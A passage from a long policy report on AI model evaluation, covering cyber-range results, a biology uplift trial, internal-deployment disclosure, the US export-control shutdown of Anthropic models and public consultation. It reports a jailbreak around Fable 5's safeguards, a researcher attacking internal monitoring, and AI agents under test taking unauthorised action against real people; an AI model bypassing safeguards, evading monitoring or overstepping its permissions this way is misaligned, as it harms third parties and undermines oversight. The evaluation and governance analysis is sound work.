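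The network also had automatic protection but no security team watching it. Such a team might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack, so the test cannot show whether the models would have escaped detection.

A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

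Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. It is harder to tell how this affected the results, because the models had fewer ways in but also less to search through. The results could also understate the danger, because AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A person steering the models might do better than the models did alone.

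AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. In particular, they bear on the definition of Critical that involves planning and carrying out a new attack on a well-defended target, given a broad goal. The GPT-5.6 card contained little evidence on that point. Almost five months after Sol's release, its failures on Zero Energy lend some support to OpenAI's decision to rate it below Critical.

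### How quickly a verdict goes out of date

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to AISI, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. By September, OpenAI was selling a model that got through a much harder range in every completed run.

OpenAI's ratings of its own models changed even faster. On 9 July it published the card that placed Sol below Critical, and on 3 September it released Astra with a Critical rating. Both ratings may have been right for the models they covered, but a hospital that read the July card and assumed it had a year to improve its defences would have been wrong within eight weeks.

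Forecasts have also underestimated how fast capabilities grow. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute cut this estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. A government that planned its testing around the slower figure would have had about half as much warning as it expected.

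Tests become outdated, as do the verdicts. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time it was used. If the next model also got a perfect score, evaluators would learn little about it, except perhaps that it was faster or cheaper to run.

Irregular, the security firm that had also tested Sol, still has a top tier of challenges, called Elite, in which neither Sol nor the new model solved any. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model solved 63% of Irregular's Easy challenges on real software and hardware, up from 14% for Sol, and 39% of the Hard ones, up from 17%. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how hard a challenge is for a model.

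Even a fast test leaves officials little time to act on the results. The institute finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, Constantin reports, and OpenAI published the model's system card four days later. AISI's findings became public two weeks after that.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Testers can build a realistic copy of a company network, but they cannot ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so developers rely heavily on written questions like those in OpenAI's virology test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring what matters, whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work.

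Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

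Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a large effect. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the internet group's or raising it to 2.6 times that rate.

Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

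The other results point to a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

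The researchers pooled the trial's data and estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Still, the trial gives more reason to expect a small benefit from those models than a large one.

### Why exam scores and real help diverge

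Experts write the exam questions in technical language, and the score measures how often the model answers correctly. A beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. In one task, the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. The AI users submitted their first requests for supplies sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

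Some skills are also hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture.

An exam can also understate the danger, because it does not measure how a model might guide someone through weeks of setbacks. A trained biologist could also get more out of the same model than these beginners did. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They tested models from mid-2025, and both the models and people's skill in using them have changed since.

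The trial is a better test than an exam, but it is too slow for a review before release. Its laboratory work alone took almost twice as long as the 30-day window in the US executive order. Two new models came out during the trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Researchers could instead run such trials continuously on the best models available and use the results to judge how far to trust the faster exams.

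### Whether release is the right moment

Release is a sensible time to check whether outsiders could misuse a model, because that is when most of them get access. It also gives regulators a definite date. But a check at release comes too late for other dangers, because a model can leak, damage systems, or influence the training of its successor while only the company's staff are using it.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four categories of disclosure. It concentrates on models that do "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes a company's own AI research or core systems, such as writing training code, generating training data and evaluating other models. It includes models that the public can also use, since they may still have far more power inside the company that built them.

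| Category | What the developer would disclose | Reason for | Reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, their scores on AI research tests and the share of computing power spent running them | Outsiders can see how fast abilities are growing inside the company | Rivals could learn the company's strategy and speed up their own research |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction and how many changes to the training process an expert reviews | Outsiders can estimate how much harm an accident could do | The company could reveal trade secrets or attract criticism |
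| Safety mitigations | The monitoring and controls in place, how the company has tried to defeat them and results from tests of misalignment | Experts can judge the protection and find weaknesses in it | Attackers or a misaligned model could learn how to get round the controls |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, how staff report concerns and how the company responds to worrying behaviour | Outsiders can see who controls the models and whether anyone is checking | Companies may avoid examining themselves closely, or excuse weak rules by pointing to a rival's |

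Charnock and colleagues propose that companies reduce most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They want a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of internal models changes significantly. They prefer regular reports to an extra section in each system card, because a card covers one release and could miss research that continues between releases.

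The early trigger matters more than the 90 days, because Astra's release came less than four weeks after OpenAI warned about it. But the developer would have to decide what counts as a significant change. Charnock and colleagues discuss requiring a new report whenever a change undermines the company's published argument that its internal use is safe. This rule is clearer, provided the original argument was specific enough for a change to undermine it.

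They admit that outsiders may be unable to verify a report, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead. This is hard to reconcile with the drawbacks of disclosure they list. If disclosing that models work for days without supervision would attract a regulator's attention, a company has a good reason to play down the practice.

Giving outside evaluators access to a company's systems is a better safeguard than trusting the company. Charnock and colleagues cite the case of David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has since assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using access the companies provided.

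A check before internal use also has to be long enough to catch faults that appear only late in a long task. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before deploying it widely inside the company. A check that short could easily miss such faults. GPT-6 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy, which tests hacking rather than alignment, took almost twice as long.

Reviewing models before internal use would slow research, and a model still in training may change the following week. A reasonable compromise is a short review before a model gets wide access to a company's systems and a fuller one before public release. The first review should cover theft, sabotage and loss of control. By release, testers also need to know how well the safeguards prevent misuse by the public.

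### What a review of one model misses

A review describes one version of a model, with a particular set of tools, at a particular time. Each of these can change after testing ends.

**Later training.** Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones six times, compared with three for the original. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck. But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Approval of the original would have been little evidence about this ability, even though both versions had the same name.

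*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC largely attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs to hacking software that works with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Security testers originally used this kind of software for defence. Someone who tested one of those models without the software would have missed what the model could do with it.

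Attackers can also run many copies of a model at once. If one agent has a 1% chance of finding a way into a system, the chance that at least one of 300 agents succeeds is about 95%, assuming they try independently. A GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy typically costs $168, so 300 runs would cost about $50,000. Copies of one model tend to fail for the same reasons, so the true chance would be lower. But agents can also share what they learn and divide up the work, which could raise it. Evaluators cannot tell which effect is larger by testing one agent.

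The limits of testing before release are most serious for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall the copies if someone discovers a new danger after the review. Monitoring, filters and restrictions on users all depend on controlling access, as the technology news site The Decoder points out, so they do not work reliably for these models.

A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. In October 2026 AISI found that this worked for open-weight protein models, but that the protection might not survive fine-tuning, the further training that anyone with the weights can carry out. A useful review would therefore test the model after a determined attempt to retrain it. Even this test would not cover the methods and tools that people invent later.

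Developers of open models are also catching up faster. AISI found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the shorter gap held for Astra, an open model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps. The gap still gives useful time to defenders with access to the strongest closed models.

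### When an imperfect test is worse than none

An imperfect test is still often better than no test. OpenAI's early tests of Astra led it to tighten its internal security, and British testers found specific holes in GPT-5.6's safeguards for the company to close. On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that the risks had changed for every organisation. None of these benefits required a complete test, only that the testers found something and someone acted on it.

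The reply fails when people relax safeguards after a model passes a test. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are dangerous. All 100 have safeguards, which prevent harm from 8 of those 10, so 2 still cause harm. Now suppose a test identifies 6 of the 10 dangerous models, and developers remove the safeguards from every model that passes. The 4 dangerous models that the test missed all cause harm, and so does about 1 of the 6 that it caught, which still have safeguards. The total rises from 2 to about 5. A pass should therefore never be the only reason to remove a safeguard, and it should expire when the model or its tools change.

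Testing can also cause harm directly. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that AI agents under test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to see what they could do. Zero Energy had no internet connection, which made the test safer but less like the conditions in which attackers would use the models. No tester should run a model with its safeguards off unless it can contain the model.

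Limited test evidence is a weaker basis for releasing a model's weights than for approving a hosted model. A regulator can approve a hosted model, watch what happens and change its decision, but published weights cannot be recalled. If testers have had only a few days and have not tried to retrain the model or give it better tools, their failure to find a danger is a reason to keep testing before anyone publishes the weights.

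## Whether a government power to stop a release can be kept within rules

A regulator who approves a hosted model after limited testing needs a way to stop it if a serious danger turns up later. No US statute written for AI gives officials that power. In June 2026 the government used an export law to force two Anthropic models off the market, and within two weeks it also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Officials had no published rules for either decision.

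### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that let them use it to identify software flaws. Amazon told senior officials on the evening of 11 June, according to *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* by keepingpacenews.

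A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. the next day. It required the company, "until further notice" (NewsTimes, 2026), to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included most foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

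The government and Anthropic describe these events very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the case for the government that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made on X. Lutnick gave his reasons in letters described in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026) and *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). Anthropic gives its side in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

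| Date | The government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | A trusted partner of both sides had shown a grave weakness. Officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused | Officials gave only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which had turned up a few minor flaws that people already knew about |
| 12 June: order | Military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models | The letter gave no details of the concern, and other public models could find the same flaws |
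| 26 June: partial return of Mythos 5 | Appropriate safeguards were in place at a list of approved organisations | The government approved access for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June: order withdrawn | A new assessment of the risk and Anthropic's commitments made the licence unnecessary | A new filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though the technique had never exposed the model's most dangerous abilities |
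| 1 July: Fable 5 back online | Commerce could reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments | The law should set rules that apply equally to all frontier developers |

Another official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that a person familiar with the matter told Semafor the White House also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. That would be a better reason for an export control than a gap in a public model's safeguards. But the claim comes from one anonymous source, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it in their conversations about the order.

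Anthropic's 12 June account was also incomplete. It described only the discovery of minor flaws, but on 30 June Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 had, in one case, also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reported that at least eight other models could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but other researchers with the Amazon report could repeat them.

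According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department. S&P Global (2026) reports that he told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. CAISI could have thought the safeguards strong overall but still found this weakness unacceptable. Outsiders cannot tell, because they know CAISI's view only through Anthropic, the company it tested.

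The order was also poorly matched to the danger. Its terms allowed an American criminal to keep using Fable 5, and such a person lost access only because Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could also keep the model from some of the researchers needed to fix it.

### What the shutdown cost

Legion LegalTech, a US company with staff in Canada, had used Fable 5 for three days. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports the company's claim that every day without the model eroded its ability to survive. Legion had reason to stress its losses because it was suing the government, and three days is a short time to become dependent on a product. But it had no warning that a government order might stop its supplier from providing the model.

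People who defend computer systems probably had the most to lose. More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives wrote to the administration on 14 June that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026)). Some of these executives worked for Anthropic's partners, so they had a stake in the outcome. Their argument is still sound if attackers could get the same help elsewhere, as Anthropic found, because the order then took that help away only from people who obeyed it.

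Spencer Fane points to a less obvious gap in contracts. Suppliers usually compensate customers for outages of a few hours, and customers can often cancel after a long failure, but an 18-day outage falls between the two. The firm advises companies to agree in advance who pays if the government switches off a model, and to have a substitute ready.

Foreign governments drew a similar lesson. Some allies had relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". The repair replaced the old filter with one that interrupts harmless programming requests more often.

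### Whether using a model is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. The legal case for the June order has several steps, and the later ones are weaker.

BIS can require one company to get a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter, without first publishing a rule. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The speed is useful because a shipment may leave before officials can finish writing a regulation.

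Lutnick relied on the version of this power in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*. It applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Iran, will get hold of an item. BIS reviews these licence applications with a presumption of denial, so requiring Anthropic to apply for a licence was close to a ban. The order also covered foreigners from every country, so even a Canadian paralegal needed a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

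As a second basis, Lutnick cited a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That provision includes an interagency process and public notice, and members of Congress later asked whether Commerce had followed the process and given notice.

Next, officials have to show that Anthropic was exporting something. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* covers sending an item out of the country. It also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the rules call a "deemed export". For example, if an American firm shows controlled chip designs to a Brazilian engineer in Texas, the law treats this as an export to Brazil.

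Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release means letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or exchanging technology or source code in speech or writing. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights, design and source code stay on servers the user never sees. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model.

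BIS itself had taken the narrower view for years. In an opinion on cloud computing, Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that selling computing capacity over the internet was not subject to the regulations and that the provider had no duty to ask customers their nationality. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to people who use software online without downloading it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring foreign remote access within export law, which would probably have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

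The government has two possible replies. One is that giving access to a model may amount to giving away the technology, if enough of the model's answers can reproduce its abilities. In a process called distillation, someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to reconstructing source code from a finished program, which a skilled engineer can sometimes do, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs.

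Rozenshtein makes a more promising argument that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, if they contain information necessary to develop or use something like an attack tool. BIS allowed for this in its 2014 opinion, which accepted that a cloud service might export technology even when it exports no software. But Fable 5 also answers harmless questions, such as those about tax forms and recipes. To justify a ban on all foreign use, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which was in dispute.

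The order probably had its strongest legal basis where it applied to foreign employees who had access to the model's weights. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 restriction on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on the public.

### Why no court settled it

Legion sued in Washington on 23 June (The Next Web (2026)), arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Its task was harder than in most challenges to a federal agency, because U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on public notice, hearings and judicial review. The exemption makes sense for tanks and missile parts, where delay or publicity could help an enemy. But when the government applies it to a consumer product, it removes most of the usual ways to contest an official's mistake.

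Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. As a result, no judge ruled on whether using a model is an export. If officials lift each future order within weeks, every lawsuit may end before a court reaches that question, and officials will expand the power by using it even though no one has confirmed that it exists.

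### What was voluntary about the GPT-5.6 delay

Sam Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick on 24 June, while the order against Anthropic was still in force. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The next day, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to limit the launch to approved partners. Axios' source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability. This request was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

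OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, the administration gave the company a "green light", and the model went on general release on 9 July. A White House official disputed the "green light" description, saying "No such permission is required or granted". Officials may only have told OpenAI that they had no further objections. That would have no legal force, but OpenAI had seen a rival lose two models and would want that assurance before launching.

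Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its limited launch voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. It was largely voluntary, since OpenAI had begun working with officials on the release before Anthropic's models went offline, and no law stopped it from launching on 26 June. But Altman accepted the limited launch reluctantly, 13 days after the Commerce Department had demonstrated its power by letter.

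In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June executive order. Because of that threat, voluntary review gives a company roughly the same choice as a licence would, but with fewer rights.

### Five questions for both cases

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), she proposes a test of whether officials are following a process or only using their discretion. A developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer each of the questions below.

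| Question | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Two named models. Commerce published no threshold, and other models that could reproduce the reported behaviour stayed on sale | A model with "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source. No published threshold |
| How long can review last? | "Until further notice". In practice 18 days | No announced limit. In practice 13 days from preview to general release |
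| Who gets access? | From 26 June, approved organisations could use Mythos 5. Commerce published no criteria | Partners whose names OpenAI gave to the government. No published criteria |
| How can a developer appeal? | It could apply for a licence, with a presumption of denial. The letters offered no hearing or appeal | Officially there was no decision to appeal against |
| What is the public told? | Anthropic announced the order. The press obtained the letter, and the government gave no official explanation at first | OpenAI announced the preview. The White House denied having approved anything |

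The fourth row is the most surprising because it shows that a voluntary system can leave the people it affects with less protection than a compulsory one. Anthropic or a customer could at least challenge a formal order in court, even under a law that makes this difficult. OpenAI's customers had nothing to challenge because, according to the government, OpenAI alone had decided to make them wait.

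De Mooy is most worried about who gets access. By August roughly 100 organisations were on the approved list, and smaller firms and researchers had no way of knowing how to join. She calls the list an industrial policy without accountability. That description fits if access lasts for months. Thirteen days of access gives a smaller advantage, though that much time with the best tool for finding software flaws could still be valuable to a security firm.

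### Five safeguards in a real emergency

The safeguards that De Mooy and others propose would have improved both cases. It is less clear whether officials would keep to them in a true emergency. Suppose that at six o'clock on a Friday evening, a tester shows officials a universal jailbreak that would let an amateur use a popular model to shut down the computers of most hospitals.

With **published thresholds**, a developer would know in advance which abilities can lead to a stop. De Mooy compares them with encryption, where governments published the key lengths that triggered export controls but kept their assessment methods secret. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish such a threshold under an existing temporary category in its control list. For safeguards that fail after release, Anthropic and its partners are drafting a score. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing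 tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, and how easy it is to find and use. A company that helps write the scale officials will use to judge it has an interest in a lenient one, but officials currently have no scale.

Any threshold also depends on which of two standards officials use, as Hoefer (2026) explains in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. They can restrict any model that has a dangerous ability, or only one that adds to what attackers can already get. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique added almost nothing, so the second standard would have left Fable 5 online. Hoefer gives the best argument for the first standard, which is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, and proof that it is new may arrive too late. The first standard is also easier to apply, because officials do not have to know what every other model can do. That ease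 is also a danger, since almost every frontier model has some ability that officials could call sensitive.

In the Friday emergency, published thresholds could fail if nobody had listed the danger. A catch-all clause for unforeseen dangers would cover such a danger, but it would give officials back most of the discretion the list was meant to remove.

De Mooy also wants a **deadline with release by default**. If time ran out, the model could go on sale unless officials named a legal power to restrict it and gave their reasons. She would allow a fixed set of outcomes, from full release to a time-limited delay or a formal restriction. The drawback is that if testing took 40 days and the law allowed 30, the public would get the model before testing was finished. A 30-day limit would have changed nothing in June, since both cases ended sooner. The main benefit of a deadline is that customers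 and developers could plan around it.

Written reasons may be the least burdensome safeguard in an emergency, because a developer cannot fix a vulnerability that officials will not describe. They do take time to draft, and a careless document could teach attackers the jailbreak. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence when the order arrived. If officials had sent a confidential page that evening with the technique attached, Anthropic might have fixed the vulnerability days sooner. Officials could publish a shorter version later, without the technical details.

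**Court enforcement** can mean asking a judge before stopping a model, or giving the developer a prompt hearing afterwards. Waiting for a judge is dangerous if attackers are already at work. A later hearing avoids that delay but can come too late to help the company. In a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a risk to the military supply chain in late February and early March 2026 and ordered agencies to stop using its products. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the record behind those actions "slim". The prospect of such a review gives officials a reason to collect evidence before they act, but that case took months, and a model can be obsolete by then.

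Equal treatment would require officials to restrict every model with the same weakness, or none. By Anthropic's count, at least eight models had the weakness in June, including a Chinese one that a US order could not reach. Testing all eight before acting would use up the weekend, while stopping all eight at once would take useful tools from far more people. A workable rule would let officials stop the first model and then give them a fixed number of days to test its closest rivals.

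The June outcome was also unequal in the duties it created. To get its models back, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. It also offered officials earlier access, dedicated staff and computing power. No legislature voted for these duties, and Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms remain undisclosed and bind only Anthropic.

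A legislature could keep most of these protections and still let officials act quickly. For example, officials could stop a model for 72 hours with a senior official's signature and a short confidential statement of the danger. To extend the stop, they would need full written reasons, a judge's approval and tests of comparable models. Officials could still stop a model by mistake or in bad faith, but that stop would last three days and leave a record. The law would also have to prevent them from starting a new 72-hour stop as soon as the old one ended.

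### A dangerous power, or a dangerous gap in the law

The summer's events support two opposite conclusions. Those who fear a stop power can point out that officials took two commercial products off the world market within about a day of a warning from another company. Kessler confirmed that no other department had to approve the letter. The administration was already in court with Anthropic, and Hegseth welcomed the order, recalling that the Pentagon had "kicked" the company out. Sacks denied that the dispute and the order were connected, and he may well be right. But when the process is secret, the public has no way to find out, and honest officials have no way to clear themselves.

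Such a power could also change how companies behave. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told Bloomberg Government that developers would spend their time competing for political favours. A lawyer quoted anonymously in the same report asked why any developer would share a model with the government if the results could lead to a ban. Dean Ball, who once advised Trump on AI, found the order "baffling" because the administration was cutting off close allies while relaxing controls on advanced chips for China.

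Others conclude that the danger comes from having no statute that grants the power. Officials recalled an AI model although Congress had never authorised them to do so. Because they had to rely on an export law meant for shipments, they acted without an AI-specific threshold, time limit or right of appeal. Just Security suggests that Commerce may be limited to one-off private orders until the government accepts broader safety rules. The export law might also fail to apply, because a court could find that remote use is not an export, or the threat could come from Americans, whom export controls do not cover. Anthropic, which had strong reason to oppose a stop power, repeated on the day of the order that government should have one, under a fair and transparent statute.

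On balance the case for a statute is stronger, because refusing to write one did not prevent the stop and only left it without rules. But sceptics are right that written limits are not enough. The regulation Lutnick used was already limited to military intelligence in a few countries, yet he applied it to every foreigner. A new statute would restrain officials only if courts could enforce its limits promptly and it replaced the use of export controls on hosted models. If both powers remained, officials could choose the one with fewer conditions.

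### What Congress has done since

Six days after the order, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They asked whether the ability that worried him was unique to Anthropic, whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard, and who could decide to restore access. They also asked whether officials had first asked the company to fix the problem, a point on which Sacks and Anthropic give very different impressions. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters. Kessler responded to calls for clearer rules by saying he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

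On 23 July, after an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues announced a bill that would require AI companies to have a "kill switch". The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce. If both became law as written, two departments could stop the same model, and Congress would have to decide which department prevailed when they disagreed.

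The Remote Access Security Act could matter sooner, because the House has already passed it. It would give BIS much clearer authority over foreign use of controlled technology through the internet. Wider authority alone would make the next order easier to defend in court, but it would not give the company that receives the order a threshold, a deadline or an appeal.

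## Whether public discussion can inform a decision to release

When the US government forced Fable 5 offline and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, officials and company leaders made the decisions and most people heard about them afterwards. Companies and governments have consulted the public about AI since 2023, but the organisers asked how AI should behave or where people should use it, not whether a company should release a particular model. These consultations are good evidence of what ordinary people can discuss and how long they need, but weaker evidence about release decisions.

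### Who has the final say

A company can call almost any consultation democratic, so it helps to measure how much power the company gives up. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale for this called the Democracy Levels. The scale is modelled on the one engineers use to rank self-driving cars by how much of the driving the machine takes over from the person. The paper's examples concern rules on how AI may persuade people. The table below applies the levels to a decision to release a model.

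| Level | Who decides | What it would mean for a release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company alone | Executives choose the date |
| 1 | The company, after asking the public a question of the company's choosing | A panel gives its views and the company interprets them as it likes |
| 2 | The public, unless the company uses a veto whose procedure or grounds it fixed in advance | A panel votes for a delay, and the delay happens unless the company formally overrides it |
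| 3 | The public, with no veto if the decision is feasible | The delay stands |
| 4 | As at Level 3, and the process starts automatically | Every model above a set threshold goes to a panel |
| 5 | The public also decides when and how such processes run | The public can change the threshold or redesign the panel |

The biggest practical change comes between Level 1, where a company can ignore an unwelcome answer by doing nothing, and Level 2, where it has to take a deliberate step to stop the decision and outsiders can ask why. Ovadya and colleagues mention a company's release decisions at Level 2, but only as a hypothetical example.

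A higher level of power is not always better, because binding a company to the decision of an unrepresentative or badly informed group could do harm. Ovadya and colleagues therefore judge the quality of a process separately from its power. They think the moral case for sharing power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who cannot easily opt out and the effects are large enough to make the process worthwhile. One of their examples is choosing the safety thresholds that a model must meet before release. Several of them work for organisations that run or promote public deliberation, so they have an interest in demand for it.

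### Five exercises, none about a release

| Exercise | Sponsor | Participants | Subject | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
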